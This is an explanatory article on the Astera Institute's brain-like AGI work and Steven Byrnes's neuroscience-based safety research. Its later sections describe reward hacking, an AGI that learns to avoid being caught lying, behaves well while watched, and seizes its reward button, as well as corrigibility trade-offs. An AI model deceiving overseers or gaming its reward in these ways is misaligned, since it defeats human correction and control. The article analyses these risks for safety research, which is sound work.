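# The Astera Institute's Obelisk project and Steven Byrnes's research on brain-like AGI safety

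## What is the Astera Institute, and what became of Obelisk?

The Astera Institute is a private research foundation in Emeryville, California. Jed McCaleb, a programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, founded it in 2020 with the biologist Seemay Chou. Astera gives grants, invests in companies, and employs its own scientists. One group, called Obelisk until early 2026, has spent several years trying to build artificial general intelligence from ideas in neuroscience. Astera separately employs Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how to make that kind of machine safe.

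Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do the full range of things that people and groups of people do by thinking, including long projects without human help. Brain-like AGI uses principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's, though it need not copy any person's brain. Most of the industry is instead pursuing AGI through large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers first train to predict text and then train further to act as assistants or agents. In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns to act so as to receive more of a numerical reward. Its reward function is the rule that decides how much reward it gets at each moment. A chess program, for example, might get 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Alignment, loosely, is the work of giving an AI the motivations people would like it to have. Byrnes uses a narrower term, technical alignment,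 for building an AGI that has the motivations its designers intended, whatever those are, so an AGI that faithfully served the tyrant who built it would count as technically aligned.

### Money promised and money spent

Before Astera, McCaleb created the file-sharing network eDonkey2000, launched the early Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox and co-founded Ripple Labs, according to *Jed McCaleb & Seemay Chou*, a donor profile from the asteroid-defence charity B612 Foundation. He also co-founded the organisation behind the Stellar payment network and, in 2021, started the space-station company Vast. Chou, a former assistant professor at the University of California, San Francisco, runs the research company Arcadia Science.

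US private foundations must file public tax returns. The figures here are in millions of dollars and come from *Astera Institute*, an entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings.

| Year | Contributions received | Total expenses | Charitable disbursements | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 352.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 352.5 |
| 2021 | 1,320.0 | 35.2 | 23.9 | 1,690.4 |
| 2022 | 131.1 | 33.3 | 10.8 | 1,736.7 |
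| 2023 | 0 | 27.5 | 5.3 | 2,003.9 |
| 2024 | 0 | 106.2 | 96.3 | 2,621.8 |

Astera received about $1.8 billion in the first three years and nothing after that. Its assets still grew by more than $600 million in 2024, despite no gifts and a $34 million deficit, presumably because things it already owned rose in value. By February 2026, a job advertisement, Astera's *Research Scientist*, put the endowment at more than $3 billion.

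In its first four years, Astera made about $40 million in charitable disbursements, which include a foundation's spending on its own research as well as its grants. The jump in 2024 was mostly grants to others. Four of them accounted for $83.3 million, according to Grantable, a database of grantmakers that draws on the same tax forms, which leaves about $13 million for everything else Astera did that year. Obelisk therefore cannot have cost much more than $50 million through 2024, excluding any computers that Astera booked as assets. It probably cost a good deal less, because the same money also paid for other researchers and projects.

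Astera's recent pledges are much larger than its past spending. In December 2025 Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a new neuroscience programme. Two months later McCaleb (2026), in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, committed over $1 billion to AGI research over the coming decade, and in March Chou (2026), in *Announcing Radial, Astera’s new life sciences division*, added up to $500 million for biology. McCaleb does not make clear whether the $1 billion includes the neuroscience money. If it does not, the three pledges total roughly $2.1 billion, which Astera's assets would cover. But $1 billion over ten years is $100 million a year, nearly as much as the whole institute spent in 2024, including grants. The 2024 return is the latest in the series and predates all three pledges, so it cannot show whether spending has started to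 rise towards them.

Every filing lists McCaleb as unpaid president. In 2024 the institute also had a salaried chief executive, Caitlin Hall. *Sharpening Astera’s focus* (McCaleb and Chou, 2026) announced a different structure, in which a central foundation handles money and administration and the research divisions beneath it run semi-independently, each under a leader with "CEO-like authority". Chou is president of the foundation. McCaleb is chief executive of the neuroscience and AGI side, a title he still held in September 2026 according to Astera's *Leadership*. He therefore both funds and runs the AGI research, and he has also sat on the institute's board. This arrangement frees the researchers from investors and customers, but it also leaves few people who can overrule him.

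### What Obelisk set out to do

As of May 2025, according to Astera's *AGI Program*, Obelisk was working on three problems. One was continual learning, the ability of an agent to keep adapting to a changing environment and taking in new information. An LLM in ordinary use can work with the text it is given, but the strengths of its internal connections don't change after training, whereas a person in a new job keeps learning for years.

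Another was how an agent connects a reward to the actions that earned it when rewards are rare and the world is complicated and partly random. If an orchard yields a poor crop five years after planting, for example, the cause could be any of thousands of decisions, or the weather. The last was how higher-level planning arises in a system that chooses one small action at a time, so that it comes to pursue a goal like moving to another city, which takes many thousands of actions.

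All of this concerns agents that act and receive rewards, so it belongs to reinforcement learning (RL) more than to text prediction. Obelisk therefore measured its progress on RL tasks it had built, at which people did much better than the best existing AI. That is a sensible test for a group that thinks mainstream AI is missing something, but outsiders can learn from it only if the group releases the tasks and scores, and Astera explicitly did not require Obelisk to publish, raise money or make a profit. By August 2025 the team was recruiting researchers to try new architectures, new formulations of RL and agents "capable of self-improvement", according to another Astera advertisement, *AI Researcher*.

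Some of the software is public. Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, is the main author of Axon, a program for simulating networks of neurons. Astera's 2022 tax return lists him as chief AGI scientist. Axon's neurons fire in discrete spikes, as real ones do, whereas its predecessor, Leabra, used a single number for each neuron's rate of firing. Rubicon, a model of how the brain learns and thinks in pursuit of goals, is built on Axon. Both model biology in detail, unlike the systems that commercial laboratories sell. O'Reilly and his collaborators host them on Computational Cognitive Neuroscience, a website that Astera helps to fund. The contributors credited on the site include four Obelisk members, among them its head of engineering, Gary Miguel, and also McCaleb himself, for active work on the simulations.

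Astera treats openness as a founding principle and now promises to release everything it funds. But Obelisk undertook to consider safety before releasing code or results, partly because some routes to AGI may be safer than others, and Astera's *AI Safety* still includes a version of that caution. In February 2026, McCaleb argued for openness, saying that progress on AGI goes better when many groups share their work than when they keep insights to themselves. If the team found a learning algorithm far better than today's, Astera would have to decide whether to put openness or caution first.

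### From Obelisk to Neuro-AI

Astera broadened its use of the name "Obelisk" before replacing it. In December 2025 the name still covered only the AGI research, with the new neuroscience programme beside it. In the job advertisement of February 2026, it covered neuroscience, AGI and safety together. Later that month, McCaleb and Chou announced their reorganisation without using the name. By April, Astera's *Neuro-AI* contained almost the same text about the team, with the same three problems and the same RL yardstick, but Astera's *Team* still listed McCaleb as chief executive of "Obelisk" that month. So the change happened between mid-February and April 2026, and at first it was little more than a new label.

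The leadership changed more than the text did. Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for working out how the primate brain recognises faces, left the University of California, Berkeley, to become chief scientist of the neuroscience division. Dileep George joined from Google DeepMind in February 2026 as head of AI. He had earlier co-founded two companies that drew on neuroscience. At Numenta he helped develop a theory of how the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, learns and reasons. At Vicarious, which Alphabet later bought, his team built a system that broke text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out bots, after training on about as few examples as a person would need. O'Reilly, still listed as chief scientist in the 2024 tax return, now has a fellowship outside the AI team. Miguel is no longer among the listed leaders, but he may still work there, because the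 list covers only senior staff.

George brought Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, also from DeepMind, to lead research on world models with hierarchical latent variables. A world model is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings behave, which it can use to predict the results of actions. Latent variables are things the system never observes directly but infers because they explain what it does observe. In a hierarchy, a few broad variables, such as being on the way to the airport, govern many detailed ones, such as which way to turn at the next corner. A planner can then work out the large steps first and fill in the small ones later.

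That interest soon showed in the research programme. By July 2026 the list of problems in Astera's *Neuro-AI* had grown from three to six. The new ones were how to learn hierarchical world models efficiently, what structures a system needs to reason about what would have happened under other circumstances, and what the neocortex can teach engineers about planning and about learning from little data. Astera had also switched its benchmarks from RL tasks to "challenge tasks" at which people beat AI. Sparse rewards stayed on the list, so the team has not given up on agents that learn from reward, but RL no longer defines the project as clearly as it did in 2025.

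Tsao's division aims to explain consciousness. In an essay that Astera published, she proposes that consciousness is the process by which the brain builds stable representations of objects, thoughts and the self, and combines them into a model of the world. Her central hypothesis is that groups of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, can each track any one object as it moves, turns or passes behind something else. Her five-year plan covers rodents, macaques and humans in parallel. The rodent work is mainly a quick way to test tools for manipulating neurons before anyone uses them in primates. In one macaque, the team wants to map activity across the whole brain with ultrasound and then trace about 100,000 neurons through the same brain. In the decisive experiments, the researchers would induce patterns of brain activity to produce a particular percept or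 thought. If the theory is right, they should be able to predict the experience they cause.

Tsao also wants to build the principles she finds into artificial systems and see whether they help, for example, a robot cope better with the real world. She expects the resulting AI to be conscious, based on a theory her experiments have not yet tested.

Astera's stated purpose has also changed. The web address that once described Obelisk now leads to Astera's *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines*, where the institute warns that AI could destroy what humans care about and says that even in the best case, people will have to change to stay relevant. Neuro-AI's stated goal is now to help people make that change.

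### Simplex, Radial and the Residency

The third part of Neuro-AI is safety, and its largest effort is Simplex, a team led by Adam Shai, a neuroscientist by training, and Paul Riechers, a physicist. They start from the view that nobody can reliably monitor or control a system without understanding it. Their theory concerns the geometric patterns in which a neural network stores what it has inferred about the source of its data. They have tested it on transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, and are now trying to recover the same kind of pattern from full-sized language models. They hope the theory will eventually apply to brains, but for now they mostly study the kind of AI that Astera's AGI team is trying to move beyond.

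Becky Pferdehirt, a former biotechnology investor, is chief executive of Radial, the life-sciences division that Chou announced in March 2026. Radial's first large in-house programme, The Diffuse Project, develops ways to measure how proteins move, whereas most structural biology records only still images. The Residency is for scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs with early-stage open projects. McCaleb and Chou said in 2026 that they would steer it towards fields in which Astera has expertise, but its residents remain a varied group. Among those Astera features, one studies reflecting sunlight to limit climate change and another builds brain-like models.

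### Steven Byrnes

Byrnes earned a bachelor's degree in physics and mathematics at Harvard and a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, then returned to Harvard for postdoctoral work. From 2015 to 2021 he worked at Draper, a nonprofit research and development laboratory. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he recalls that he was already blogging about AGI safety as a hobby in 2019. He made it his full-time job in 2021, at first as an independent researcher funded by grants.

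Byrnes spent the first months of 2022 writing *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts that sets out most of the ideas he has worked on since. He finished it in May, before he joined Astera, so his main ideas did not come out of Obelisk. He joined in the middle of that year, when McCaleb offered him a place.

Byrnes also seems never to have belonged to Obelisk, although the two are easy to confuse because they share an employer and an interest in brains. In April 2026, Astera's staff list still labelled Shai and Riechers "Obelisk", but it placed Byrnes among the Fellows, with O'Reilly and the quantum-computing pioneer Michael Nielsen. Fellows typically have several years of support and choose their own work. Byrnes works from Boston, across the country from Emeryville. Since 2019 he has worked on the danger that somebody will reach AGI by reverse-engineering the learning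 algorithm of the human cortex, or by reinventing something like it. George, who has debated that danger with him in public, now leads a team at Astera that is looking to the cortex for its algorithms.

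## How does the brain come to want things, in Byrnes's model?

Byrnes argues that a learning algorithm copied from the human cortex would not want anything by itself. He thinks wants arise from a constant exchange between the cortex, which learns, and a much smaller set of innate circuits, which reward it. He makes this case in the neuroscience posts of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), which he was still revising in June 2026. He presents them as his own beliefs and doesn't claim to speak for neuroscience as a whole.

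### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they learn from scratch. A system that learns from scratch starts with no useful content, like a randomly initialised neural network. Its early output helps the animal no more often than chance would, and it improves only with experience. Byrnes thinks this describes the cortex, the cerebellum (at the back of the head) and the striatum (a large structure deep in the forebrain). Together with the hippocampus and much of the amygdala, they form what he calls the Learning Subsystem. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes wire up in detail and which work from birth.

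In the second post, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes puts the Learning Subsystem at more than 90% of the brain's volume. He lowered the figure from 96% in July 2024 after deciding that he had wrongly included the thalamus, which does more than help the cortex learn, and the pallidum, parts of which he now regards as an extension of the brainstem.

The claim allows for genes to specify the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. It is also narrower than the claim that the brain is "plastic", which only means that something in it changes lastingly. For example, mice have a circuit in the hypothalamus that strengthens as they win fights and makes them more aggressive. That circuit is plastic, but it essentially just counts victories, with perhaps one adjustable number. A system that learns from scratch may have billions of adjustable numbers,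 and will probably work better with more.

Because the cortex starts out empty, genes can't easily attach instincts to it. To a mouse, a dark patch expanding overhead usually means a diving bird. The visual cortex may well learn to recognise that pattern, but which neurons will represent it can't be predicted, so evolution could not connect them to an escape response. In the third post, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that this is why the brainstem has its own visual system, cruder than the cortex's but with fixed wiring. The same problem applies to wants. For example, different neurons represent the concept of debt in different people, if they have it at all, and the Steering Subsystem contains no concept of debt.

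Byrnes thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems half a billion years ago. His model may recall the "triune brain", a popular theory of the 1960s and 1970s, but he rejects that theory's claim that evolution stacked a rational neocortex on top of an emotional brain and a reptilian one.

### One decision, step by step

Suppose someone sitting downstairs feels cold and thinks of fetching a sweater from upstairs. In Byrnes's model, this thought is a pattern of activity that the cortex produces across much of its surface. The pattern includes the plan, the expected result and whatever the person is seeing and feeling at the time.

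A bank of learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, then responds to that pattern. There may be hundreds of them, mostly in the striatum and amygdala, and each outputs a single number. For example, one predicts goosebumps, another the release of the stress hormone cortisol, and another whether the person is about to eat. The largest predictor by far estimates how good the thought is overall. Genes fix what each number stands for, which they can't do for neurons in the cortex. Innate circuits can therefore use the numbers as a scorecard without having any concept of a sweater.

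The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with its own information about pain, temperature, hunger and so on. It then sends back valence, Byrnes's term for the brain's moment-to-moment signal of whether the current thought is worth keeping and acting on. If valence is high, the thought persists and starts to move muscles. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another, such as staying on the sofa under a blanket. People therefore compare many of their options one after another. Byrnes thinks other vertebrates do too, citing hippocampal recordings that show rats at a fork in a maze imagining first one route and then the other.

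Climbing the stairs takes perhaps thirty seconds, before anything good has happened. During the climb, the Steering Subsystem has no independent evidence about how the plan is going, so it returns the predictor's output unchanged, and that keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, innate circuits detect warmth and soft fabric and replace the prediction with a value based on those sensations. Dopamine neurons carry a training signal back to the predictor, which adjusts so that the thought of the sweater scores closer to that value next time.

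Byrnes believes that the predictors for goosebumps, cortisol and the rest have their own training signals, many of them also carried by dopamine. He says the evidence he has found fits this idea but is not very solid.

### Learning from dopamine

The training rule resembles temporal-difference learning, a standard method in RL. It stores a value V(s) for each situation s, which estimates the reward still to come, and corrects that estimate after every step:

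V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received on the way to it. The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the system's earlier prediction and its updated one. The learning rate α sets how much of this error to correct at once, and γ sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. Since the 1990s, many neuroscientists have interpreted bursts and dips in dopamine as a signal of the prediction error. Dopamine neurons fire faster than usual when things go better than expected and slower when they go worse.

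Suppose a rat sees a cue, then a lever, and then gets food. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 1. The food is worth 1, and every value starts at 0. The trial ends with the food, so nothing after it has value.

| Trial | Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cue to lever | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0 − 0) | V(cue) = 0 |
| 1 | Lever to food | 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0) | V(lever) = 0.5 |
| 2 | Cue to lever | 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) | V(cue) = 0.25 |
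| 2 | Lever to food | 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) | V(lever) = 0.75 |

The cue gains value on the second trial because it leads to a lever that already has value, even though food never comes straight after the cue. With more trials, both values approach 1.

Value moves back only one step per trial. If each step lasts 0.3 seconds, a holiday planned a month ahead is nearly nine million steps away, so learning to look forward to it one step at a time would take far too many trials. Byrnes argues that people can learn faster because thoughts last much longer than steps. The idea "I'm going on holiday" is active both when someone books the flight and when they reach the beach, so a predictor that learns to respond to that idea at the beach will also respond to it during booking.

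Byrnes also departs from the textbook account, in which values estimate the sum of all future rewards. He thinks the brain comes closer to predicting the next evaluation from the Steering Subsystem, whenever that arrives. A stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds does not seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty, which is hard to explain if the brain adds up rewards over time. The rat example has only one reward, so both versions give the same numbers there.

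### What valence might explain

In 2023 Byrnes wrote a five-post series on valence. Psychologists generally use the word for how pleasant or unpleasant something feels, but he uses it in a sense closer to motivation. A person filling in a tax return may not enjoy it, but the thought of carrying on must have positive valence or they would stop.

Because valence affects which thoughts last, it also affects what people believe. If a scientist's favourite theory is in trouble, the thought "I was wrong" may score so badly that she drops the thought and never looks hard at the evidence. Byrnes explains motivated reasoning this way. Similarly, depression could be a state in which nearly every thought scores badly, so that no plan lasts long enough to act on, and mania could be the reverse. Byrnes applies the same signal to social status and to the halo effect, the tendency to assume that a person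 with one good quality has others. These explanations are suggestive, but psychologists had described the patterns long before. Showing that one signal could produce them is much weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Byrnes makes the bolder claim that every human desire comes, directly or indirectly, from the Steering Subsystem. He thinks innate drives lie behind both sides of a hunger striker's apparent struggle between reason and appetite, with social instincts behind the wish for freedom. Something has to make freedom matter to the striker, and Byrnes doesn't believe that a system that only learns to predict the world can do so. He compares the cortex to MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind that would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

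In his posts of 2019 and 2020, Byrnes drew on predictive coding, the theory that the cortex constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors, and treated a command to move as a kind of prediction about the body. He still thinks the cortex predicts, but he rejects the free energy principle, Karl Friston's much broader idea that living things perceive and act so as to minimise a measure of surprise. He considers the principle true by definition, and so little help in working out how a brain operates. He also complains that it blurs wanting with expecting, when people can plainly do either without the other.

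### The salt-starved rats

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a rat experiment that tests part of the model more directly. The researchers trained 12 rats to associate a metal lever with a horrible taste. Whenever the lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a sound, a tube squirted a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. A second lever was paired with sugar water, and a third with nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

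The researchers then injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone that together mimic severe salt deficiency, a state the animals had never been in. The next day they presented the levers again, at first without any salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it at least ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable.

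Later tests confirmed the craving. When the salt solution did arrive, the rats mostly licked as they would for something tasty. Overnight they drank an average of 20.67 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with 2.67 ml in their normal state. Some days later, when their sodium had returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution again.

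A single stored value can't produce this. Suppose training had left V(lever) at −1. The injections would not change that number, because the temporal-difference rule updates a value only after new experience. The rats had not yet had any, so they should have avoided the lever. With a learning rate of 0.5, even a taste of salt worth +1 would then have raised the value only to 0.

Reward clearly depends on the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below baseline in normal animals, but rose higher than it did for sugar in animals that were short of sodium. This dependence isn't enough to explain why Robinson and Berridge's rats approached the lever before tasting anything. They must have remembered what the lever predicted separately from how good or bad it had been.

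Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, explains the result with two entries on the scorecard. One is the overall guess, which is still that the lever is bad. The other is a learned prediction of a salty taste, which is the same whether or not the rat needs salt. The Steering Subsystem has an innate rule that salt is good when sodium is low, so it overrides the negative guess with positive valence. When sodium returns to normal, the rule stops applying and the overall guess determines the valence again.

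Rats don't always manage this, though. In experiments by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the researchers later tested them thirsty, the rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes suspects that delay makes the difference. The salt came the moment the lever withdrew, whereas these rats had to press and then walk over to drink, and he thinks that predictions of bodily reactions fade over even a few seconds. His explanation fits well with a related experiment on hunger, in which rats needed retraining to adjust their lever pressing but not to adjust how often they opened the flap in front of the food, the last step before eating.

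Byrnes acknowledges that the salt rats might once have eaten slightly salty food while slightly short of salt, in which case the ordinary value predictor could have generalised from that experience. In January 2026 he added that he had oversimplified how quickly bodily predictions fade, at least in humans. He has also marked his first attempt to explain the rats, *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* from 2020, as out of date and full of mistakes. His model therefore didn't predict the result, since he adjusted it over several years when he already knew the result.

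Robinson and Berridge's own explanation builds on *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009). They add log κ to the learned value, where κ reflects the current state of the body. During training κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and has no effect. If salt deficiency raises log κ to 3, a learned value of −1 becomes +2. Robinson and Berridge accept that the rat still needs to remember which lever means salt, so that the boost goes only to that one.

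The two explanations are therefore similar and differ mainly over where the brain does the calculation. Byrnes puts the innate rule in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Robinson and Berridge emphasise a wider circuit that includes the striatum, where they found the largest rise in a marker of recent activity when salt-deficient rats saw the lever. But we can't tell from a rise in activity which region calculated the new value, so the experiment supports Byrnes's general account much more than his claim about where the calculation happens.

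### Does the cortex really start from scratch?

Learning from scratch is the most disputed part of the model, but it has some support at Astera. O'Reilly has endorsed the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, and Byrnes expects George would agree with most of it. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, describes the two subsystems enthusiastically. Its writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals for different parts of the cortex.

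Many evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, would disagree. They hold that the mind contains specialised innate modules for problems such as choosing a mate or spotting a cheat. They argue that an all-purpose learner could never discover within one lifetime which choices would leave it with more descendants. Byrnes agrees that evolution has to supply the standards for judging choices, but he puts them in the Steering Subsystem, which rewards the cortex for meeting them.

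He also argues that the cortex looks much the same all over, although different parts handle vision, language and planning. That makes sense if one learning algorithm is receiving different inputs, but he can't see how it would make sense if each region held its own innate program. The uniformity is only approximate, because regions differ in their layers, cell types and development, and Byrnes has to treat those differences as settings of a single algorithm.

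Byrnes argues against "evolutionary pretraining", the view that the cortex learns but evolution gave it a head start, much as engineers pretrain a neural network before adapting it to a new task. He says the fine wiring is partly random. In the cerebellum, about 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals before passing them on, and he doubts that a genome of less than a gigabyte could specify each connection. Even genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the inputs to the next layer arrive shuffled, evolution can't have preset that layer to interpret them.

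This argument is strongest for the cerebellum and the fly. In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader objected that neighbouring input cells in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, so shuffling them would do little harm. The reader also pointed out that animals that had never seen anything, because researchers had sewn their eyelids shut, still have neurons tuned to lines at particular angles. Byrnes allows for learning before birth and suggests that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina could serve as practice data. That may be right, but it makes his hypothesis harder to test. Even in the fly, according to a discussion under the fourth post, *The short-term predictor*, some predictor neurons also seem to receive unshuffled signals, which evolution could in principle have wired in advance.

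The neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning, since many animals can do impressive things soon after birth. Byrnes objects that Zador treats the brain as a single unit. A newborn's skills show that some part of the brain works from the start, which could be the brainstem. Byrnes cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, who concluded that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond.

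That is good evidence about movement, but it doesn't show how much structure the rest of the cortex has at birth. Byrnes says his confidence comes mostly from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept leading to satisfying explanations. Another theorist could say the same of a rival assumption. The dispute may matter less for AGI than for biology. The reader who raised the sewn eyelids eventually agreed that a program could plausibly learn from scratch to do what the cortex does, though it might take longer without the shortcuts evolution provided.

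## Why would a brain-like AGI be dangerous, and what does Byrnes propose?

If the cortex has no goals until innate circuits reward it, anyone who builds an AGI around the cortex's algorithm has to replace those circuits with a reward function. Byrnes thinks nobody knows how to write one that would make an AGI care about people. He described this danger in *My AGI Threat Model* in March 2021, and it is still the central concern of the 2026 revision of *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*.

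### From reward to indifference

Programmers can only reward what their code can measure, and a good optimiser finds unintended ways to raise the measurement. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared, and never finished the race. Concern for people is much harder to measure than progress round a course.

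Byrnes expects trouble even with a good reward function. A brain-like AGI acts on learned predictions of value, which may be tied to the wrong cause of a reward or to a concept that changes meaning as the AGI learns more. Developers will also add rewards because they make the AGI more capable. A reward for curiosity, for example, speeds up learning but gives the AGI a drive unrelated to human welfare.

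An AGI that was indifferent to people could do great harm without malice. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch you off, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. An AGI that cared only about its goal would therefore have a reason to deceive or disempower the people in its way.

When an agent misbehaves today, its developers switch it off, edit the reward and try again. Byrnes predicts in *My AGI safety research* that this approach will eventually start to fail catastrophically. Suppose the developers penalise every lie they detect. The penalties fit "don't lie" and "don't get caught lying" equally well, and an AGI that has learned not to get caught can earn more reward. It would behave well while watched and wait for a better opportunity. In 2025 Byrnes argued that this kind of scheming results naturally from any reward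 function that depends only on outward behaviour and its effects.

Byrnes doesn't expect market pressure to fix this in time. An AGI that wanted only to have its reward button pressed would do profitable work for whoever held the button until it could seize the button.

The early steps of this argument are well supported, because RL agents routinely exploit loopholes. The last step depends more on how fast AGI improves. If AGI improved slowly, developers could learn from failed attempts at deception while the agent was still too weak to do much damage. But Byrnes expects it to improve very quickly, and to need far less computing power than most people think.

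### LeCun's hand-written cost

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, published *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a design for an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. The agent chooses actions that keep its "intrinsic cost" low. Programmers write this cost by hand, and training never changes it. LeCun suggested that it might be low when the agent stands up, meets something new or perceives joy in nearby humans. A separate "critic" learns to predict future costs. The intrinsic cost is a reward function with the sign reversed, so the design is close to what Byrnes thinks the brain does.

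Byrnes replied in 2023 that the design had an unsolved technical alignment problem. For example, to write the item about joy, programmers need code that detects joy, perhaps from faces and voices. The agent could lower its cost by making people's lives better, but also by drugging them, forcing them to smile, or surrounding itself with screens showing faces that the detector scores higher than any real one. The item about novelty has a similar flaw, because the agent would seek new situations whether or not anyone wanted it to.

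LeCun replies that engineers will refine the objectives and add guardrails by trial and error, as they have with other machines. So the disagreement is again about whether trial and error still works on an agent that can plan around it. Byrnes's criticism shows that LeCun had not supplied a safe intrinsic cost, but it doesn't prove that one is impossible.

Byrnes also thinks that a single reward can't train every part of such a system. DeepMind researchers argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising reward could produce all the abilities of intelligence. Byrnes replied that a world model has to learn from its prediction errors, or it will learn wishful thinking, and that parts trained on different signals may work against each other. He doesn't expect a clever AGI to reason its way to kindness either, because he is a moral antirealist and doesn't believe there are moral facts that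 would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind.

### Why not build an AGI without goals?

Instrumental convergence applies to consequentialist preferences, which are about what the world will be like in the future rather than how one acts now. Leaving these preferences out might seem safest. Under process-based supervision, for example, people approve or reject each step an AI takes and don't reward it for how things turn out later.

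Byrnes argued in 2023 that an AGI trained this way would probably be safer but much less capable. Someone who badly wants a better solar cell notices when an approach is failing, learns the missing chemistry and tries again. Byrnes doubts that a system that doesn't care about the result would do the same.

He therefore wants an AGI to care about both future states and other things. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) discusses how an AGI could be corrigible, meaning that it would let people correct it or shut it down. Many researchers think that corrigibility conflicts with having goals, since an AGI that has been shut down can't achieve anything. Byrnes pointed out that people also care about things other than future states. For example, a man who enjoys taxi rides might reasonably pay for one that ends where it began. An AGI could similarly want a better solar cell and also want to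 act, at every moment, in a way that keeps people in control. It would then dislike the idea of deceiving its operators, even if deception would produce the solar cell sooner.

The danger is that the AGI eventually finds a way to satisfy its consequentialist preference that its other preference doesn't rule out. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, a post from July 2026, Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants people to feel as much pleasure as possible but also wants to follow social norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted. He answers that the AGI can also look ahead when it considers norms, so its desire to follow them would count against such a scheme.

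He adds that a very weak desire for pleasure does nothing and a very strong one overrides everything else, so some range in between should let it matter without taking over. That makes a workable balance plausible, but it doesn't show that the range is safe, wide enough to hit, or stable as the AGI learns. Byrnes accepts that the argument isn't conclusive and that nobody knows the right setting.

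### Controlled AGI and social-instinct AGI

Byrnes has two general ideas for how to give an AGI good motivations. One, which he has called "controlled AGI", is to choose a desire and install it. The AGI would first learn about the world, perhaps from videos. Programmers would then find the pattern of activity that represents, say, human flourishing, and edit the AGI's value predictor to give high scores to thoughts containing that pattern. This would require people to identify concepts inside a learned model, so Byrnes once suggested buying Cyc, a huge hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, to help label them.

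Continued learning makes it hard to keep an AGI's values as its programmers intended. Suppose they train an AGI to like honesty by labelling examples. If they keep training it on new labels, it will eventually reach unfamiliar situations in which the labels no longer match what they meant by honesty. If they stop, the AGI's understanding of the world will keep changing until the old training no longer has the effect they intended. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable, but he now thinks developers will mostly have to keep updating the training, because people face the same choice and mostly keep updating too.

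The other idea is "social-instinct AGI", in which programmers work out which innate drives make people kind and write something similar into the reward function. Byrnes currently prefers it. Some people turn out wise and kind, so he knows the approach can work at least in humans. He would leave out spite, the urge to pick fights and other drives that an AGI is better off without. In 2025 he decided that the two ideas were points on a spectrum, although he wrote that this hadn't helped him much.

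Both require someone to predict what an AGI will want, given its reward function. RL researchers have developed many ways to maximise a reward but paid much less attention to which rewards would produce a decent agent. At the end of 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design to fill that gap. He thinks rewards for outward behaviour lead to scheming, so he is most interested in rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking, as he believes some human drives do.

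### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes sketched a brain circuit for human social instincts in 2024 and worked out its effects on everyday life in 2025. In his account, innate detectors for faces, voices and other signs of a person signal to the Steering Subsystem that somebody is there. Thinking about that person's feelings then briefly activates some of the same predictions that the observer's own feelings would, and innate circuits detect them. If the observer regards the person as a friend, the friend's pleasure is rewarding and the friend's distress is unpleasant, which Byrnes calls Sympathy Reward. For an enemy, these reactions are reversed.

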